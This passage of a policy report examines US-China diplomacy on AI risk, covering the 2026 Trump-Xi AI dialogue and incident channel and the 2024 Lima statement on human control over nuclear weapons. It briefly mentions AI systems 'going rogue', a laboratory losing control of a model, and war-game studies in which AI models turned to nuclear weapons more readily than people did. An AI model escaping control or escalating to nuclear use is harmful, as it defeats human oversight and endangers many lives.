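Whether talks are useful also depends on how seriously Beijing takes these dangers. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment and joined Gewirtz in the conversation, said the subject had risen on the Chinese agenda but officials had not made up their minds. He said the 2024 version of a Chinese framework on AI safety and governance was very general, while the 2025 revision gave more space to misuse, loss of control and lost jobs. A new working group on technical standards for AI safety had also started work under Zhou Bowen, the head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Sheehan had heard conflicting reports about Mythos, with some Chinese officials dismissing it as one more cyber problem and others apparently shaken.

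Gewirtz and Sheehan disagreed about why China had worried less than the United States about terrorists using AI to make biological or chemical weapons. Sheehan suggested, in what he offered as a half-baked idea, that China does not feel besieged by foreign terrorists as Americans do. Gewirtz called this "a bad take". He said the Party under Xi plans for catastrophe more than any other regime he can think of, and he attributed its relative calm to assumptions about what AI can do, which may be changing. If Gewirtz is right, demonstrations of AI's capabilities could persuade Beijing of the danger faster than diplomacy could. On Sheehan's view, the two governments would continue to fear different things. Neither man had direct evidence of what China's leaders thought.

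Gewirtz also expects China to regulate its AI companies more severely. The Party was at first content with the internet giants as long as they censored what it wanted, and only later cracked down on the financial and social risks they posed. He sees no way for the AI companies to avoid a similar crackdown.

### Leaders and experts

Gewirtz doubted that Trump and Xi could settle much of this themselves. He imagined them agreeing that AI matters and leaving others to work out what to do about it.

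Sheehan thought the work should happen at that lower level. He had "very low expectations" of a grand bargain in which each side holds back if the other does, or of a hotline that either side would use as soon as something went wrong. He wanted technical officials to exchange information on how to test models for dangerous abilities. He said Chinese laboratories do far less of this testing than American ones. They already do a lot of compliance work for their own government and add little voluntary testing, while American laboratories have historically faced few rules and put more effort into voluntary tests.

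Sheehan argued that the United States is safer if China tests its own models well, because those models are capable enough to matter to everyone even if they trail American ones. He was not proposing that the two countries test models together. He acknowledged that learning how to test for an ability can help a laboratory build it, but he thought governments could still share fairly general information about testing methods. Specialists disagree about how much can be shared safely. Even this exchange would probably have gone beyond what Washington was willing to do in Geneva.

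### The AI agreements of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the first two meetings together produced an agreement to improve communication on AI risks. The specific arrangements date from the September visit.

A week before that summit, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) argued in the *Time* article *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that the two countries still had plenty to discuss, even though they "aren't ready to slow down". The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wanted the governments to seriously discuss the risk of humans losing control of the most advanced models, and pointed to recent incidents of AI systems going rogue.

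In Washington the two governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had made clear what kind of incident would justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other. This is a serious gap, because a laboratory that loses control of a model may not know for days what has happened, and its government may not want a rival to find out.

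The two sides again published different texts. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and the White House announced that both countries had agreed to use his term. But the Chinese version, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the American one, uses "AI" throughout. The two texts are otherwise almost identical in substance, and match more closely than the Woodside readouts did. In both, the two sides promised a "next" exchange, by November in the American version and in November in the Chinese one. They probably called it "next" because officials had already discussed AI during trade consultations just before the summit, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported.

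Bessent had pressed for the incident channel during those consultations. The Treasury now had a prominent role in both the talks and the chip controls, as Chhabra's directorate had under Biden.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sheehan had proposed something similar in May. Trump, however, had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Beijing had wider ambitions, and in October Wang called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). China had asked for much the same in Geneva.

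After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human taking part. This would be the most important result of the year, but the Chinese account is much less specific. In Xinhua's report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (edited by Xiong for Guangming Online, 2026), Xi called for closer coordination against the security risks of AI and for keeping it "always" under human control. Trump asked for more cooperation on super intelligence, farm products and energy. The report does not mention military decisions. Until Beijing confirms the commitment or the two governments publish a text, it rests on Bessent's description, which does not define a major operation or human involvement.

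The chip dispute did not stop the leaders from discussing AI. The new American rule took effect on the day they met, but Beijing's readout did not mention chip controls, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), whereas in 2024 the Chinese side had objected on the record. Analysts quoted in the article thought Xi was content to keep talking and concede little. This closely resembles the approach Gewirtz attributed to Beijing in 2023.

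It is unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place. Neither Xinhua's report on Shenzhen nor Bessent's reported remarks afterwards mention it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

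## The 2024 statement on human control over nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi took only one specific position together on AI and security. At their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024, they endorsed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The quotation is from the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Each government put the position in a single sentence in its own summary of the meeting, and the presidents did not sign a joint document.

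### The wording in Washington and Beijing

The Chinese foreign ministry's main account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), has the same sentence in English, except that the presidents "stressed" the need rather than "affirmed" it. A few hours later, a ministry spokesperson issued a fuller account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which used "affirmed".

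The American and Chinese accounts differ more in the surrounding text. In the American readout, the two leaders also affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems and stressed that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The main Chinese account left out both points, but the spokesperson's account included them, so Beijing did endorse the whole statement.

The nuclear sentence does not mention AI. Only its position among the passages on AI shows that the two governments were worried about AI. The link is closest in the Chinese-language version, Xinhua's report by Han and Yang, where the nuclear commitment is the last clause of a long sentence about AI governance. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, singled out the nuclear line as the one notable development in an American readout that otherwise largely repeated the Woodside readout.

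### How the two governments got there

In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, formerly the NSC's senior director for arms control, and Chris McGuire described how the American commitment behind the Lima statement began. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, recommended restrictions on the use of AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. McGuire, who had worked for the commission, then suggested at the White House that the government rule out such use altogether. He remembers Pentagon officials finding the idea "weird" and asking why anyone would do such a thing. He thinks the commitment slipped into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the official statement of US nuclear policy, almost because they had more important things to deal with.

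In the review, the United States promised to keep a "human in the loop", meaning a person who must take part before a system can act. The promise covers every step "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Vaddi said the United States was the first of the five nuclear states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises to make this promise. Britain and France adopted versions of the promise the same year.

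Washington then sought the same commitment from the other two, China and Russia. In June 2023 Sullivan proposed that all five agree to keep a human in the loop, as part of a wider set of measures including crisis communications and advance notice of missile launches. In early May 2024, shortly before the Geneva talks, a State Department official publicly invited China and Russia to match the American, British and French commitment. Tarun Chhabra disclosed in June that Beijing did not accept the American position.

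In September, 60 of the 100 countries at a summit on military AI in Seoul adopted a non-binding text that included human control over nuclear weapons, but China again did not sign on, according to GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment*. The US position had not been entirely consistent. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, noted in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) that the State Department's 2023 draft declaration on military AI contained the nuclear commitment and the current version does not.

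In October 2024 the administration strengthened the rule domestically by issuing a national security memorandum on AI. The accompanying framework barred US agencies from using AI to take the human out of the loop in nuclear decisions. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* mentioned the prohibition in its coverage of the Lima statement the following month.

Nobody has fully explained why Beijing changed its position. When a reporter in Lima asked, Sullivan replied, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today," and declined to elaborate, according to the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) wrote that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate and that Chinese officials are inherently sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk. Russia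 had also opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so China could not accept it from Washington without visibly disagreeing with Moscow.

The sentence had also shrunk by the time China accepted it, which may have helped.

| Text | Who accepted it | What humans must control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | United States | Actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision to start or end nuclear use |
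| Seoul summit text, September 2024 | 60 countries, but not China | Actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | United States and China | The decision to use nuclear weapons |

### What the words rule out

The Lima statement covers the decision to authorise a nuclear strike. Neither government defined "human control" or specified who the human must be, how much time that person must have, or how well they must understand the advice they receive. How much the statement restricts a military therefore depends on where in the chain of command that military uses AI.

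The statement plainly rules out an AI system that could detect an attack and launch missiles in reply without human approval. The nearest precedent is Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, a Soviet system for retaliating even if the leadership had been killed. McGuire thinks Moscow wanted automation because it did not trust its own people to carry out a launch order, a problem he believes the United States does not have. Russia is not a party to the Lima statement, and neither of the two countries that made it is known to have the kind of system it rules out.

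The statement is harder to apply to an AI warning system. Software that combines satellite and radar data could warn the president of incoming missiles, and the president, with only a few minutes to decide, could believe the warning and order a strike. Even if the warning was false, both governments could say they had kept to the Lima wording, because a human made the decision. In a Lawfare podcast, the journalist Joshua Keating asked what a human in the loop actually means "if the human is getting all their information from AI". Kimball calls this danger automation bias, the usual term for people's tendency under stress to trust a computer's advice over their own judgement.

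The American rule of 2022 goes further because it also covers "informing" the president. It requires a person to take part in the critical steps that produce a warning, though it does not ban AI from warning systems. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, also calls for meaningful human control over nuclear decision-making processes, which include much more than the final order.

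Neither Vaddi nor McGuire wants to keep AI out of these systems. McGuire called excluding it "profoundly wrong" because he expects AI to greatly improve early warning. Vaddi argues that faster and more accurate detection could give a president more time to think, which is a benefit if commanders leave that time to the president. Kimball fears that they will use the speed to move faster instead, and that an enemy could corrupt the data. He proposes keeping warning algorithms physically disconnected from launch authority. This would prevent an automatic launch but would not help a president who believes a false alarm.

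The statement also does not rule out using AI to recommend targets. Vaddi described software that could advise a president that one target no longer matters, or that another has already been destroyed. He thinks it might reduce the number of weapons a country needs, for example by locating a mobile missile launcher precisely enough that one conventional weapon could replace two or three nuclear ones. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that commanders under pressure could end up choosing only from responses that an algorithm has drawn up. Kimball would ban AI from selecting nuclear targets altogether.

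Vaddi also raised the possibility that a president might approve a general plan and autonomous weapons already in the region might then find and attack the individual targets. No American nuclear weapon works this way now. The Lima wording would arguably allow it, since a human made the original decision. The 2022 rule is stricter because it also covers "executing" the decision. Congress has since called for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's orders, and Vaddi thinks that wording may require each commander down the chain to take part. McGuire said he would be comfortable with a firm line against fully autonomous nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future.

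### Is the statement worth anything?

The easiest criticism of the statement is that Biden and Xi renounced something nobody intended to do. Sullivan largely conceded this in Lima, telling reporters he saw no imminent risk of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons. He was concerned that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. He answered the criticism in his 2026 article, writing that "there is no such thing as low-hanging fruit" with the Chinese government.

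The long negotiation partly supports his view. If the sentence had not mattered to either side, Beijing could have accepted it much sooner. But Beijing's reluctance does not show that it ever considered automating a launch. China has long resisted American attempts to draw it into formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller, and it may have objected more to discussing nuclear weapons with Washington than to the principle of human control.

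Renouncing a bad idea early can also be useful because it means giving up little. McGuire argued that taking the human out of the first nuclear decision would add much risk for very little military benefit. He cited studies in which AI models playing war games turned to nuclear weapons more readily than people did, though Vaddi cautioned that such results depend on what a game is designed to test. Militaries may find the option harder to give up once they rely on the technology.

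Verification is a more serious problem. Inspectors can count missiles, but as Sullivan acknowledged, it is much harder to count algorithms or to work out everything a given algorithm can do. Vaddi called the way each country is building AI into its military "a well-kept secret". Neither government is likely to open its nuclear command software to the other, and an inspector who did see it could not be sure it would be the same the next day. Kimball suggests that nuclear states regularly report the AI tools they use, and their safeguards, to a standing group of experts. Other countries could then question those reports, but they would still be relying on what each government chose to disclose.

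Sullivan called the statement an agreement. Vaddi, who worked on the same policy, said "I wouldn't call it an agreement" and described it as the same sentence in two readouts, which he counted as a win by the standards of US–China arms control. Vaddi's description is more accurate, because neither side accepted a legal obligation. Sullivan said in Lima that he had no assurances that the incoming Trump administration would carry the statement forward.

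Sullivan defends the statement mainly as a beginning. He called it the two presidents' first substantive joint statement on the national security risks of AI, and said it showed that the two countries could manage a danger together while competing. In Lima he spoke of "building a foundation" for work on both nuclear risk and AI safety. By that argument, its value depends largely on what the two governments did next.

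### Gewirtz's part in the record

Gewirtz was probably senior director for China and Taiwan by the time of the Lima meeting, and his office's work included direct diplomacy with Beijing. He appears to have said very little in public about the statement, and no detailed account of it from him is available. Sullivan presented the statement to the press and later defended it in print, while Vaddi and McGuire have explained where the policy came from. Neither Sullivan's article nor the ChinaTalk conversation mentions Gewirtz. The statement fits his 2020 advice to negotiate redlines with China where the danger was greatest, but that is not evidence that he proposed or negotiated it.

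### Has anyone built on it?

The United States has kept its rule. Vaddi reports that early in 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of AI, a Pentagon spokesperson said that a human must still be in the loop for any decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States repeated the fuller 2022 commitment, including the words "informing and executing", in its report to that year's Non-Proliferation Treaty conference. Russia told the same conference that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces. Kimball collected these declarations in July 2026 and lists no new one from China after the Lima statement.

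In December 2025 the UN General Assembly urged nuclear states to publish policies keeping AI in their command systems under human control. AI was already moving into those systems. The head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, told Congress in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission of interpreting large streams of data. Kimball found that the major nuclear powers had held no sustained talks on how each would put the principle of human control into practice.

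The two governments do not appear to have jointly reaffirmed the Lima sentence in 2025 or 2026. They came closest in Shenzhen in November 2026, with an understanding on major military operations that Bessent described but Beijing has not confirmed. A nuclear strike is a major military operation, so the understanding would cover the Lima principle and extend it to conventional war. But Bessent's remarks, as AsiaOne reported them, did not mention nuclear weapons or Lima. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

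On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). Neither pledge mentions AI. The dialogue could still matter for the Lima statement because it would include Russia, whose opposition had made the sentence harder for China to accept.
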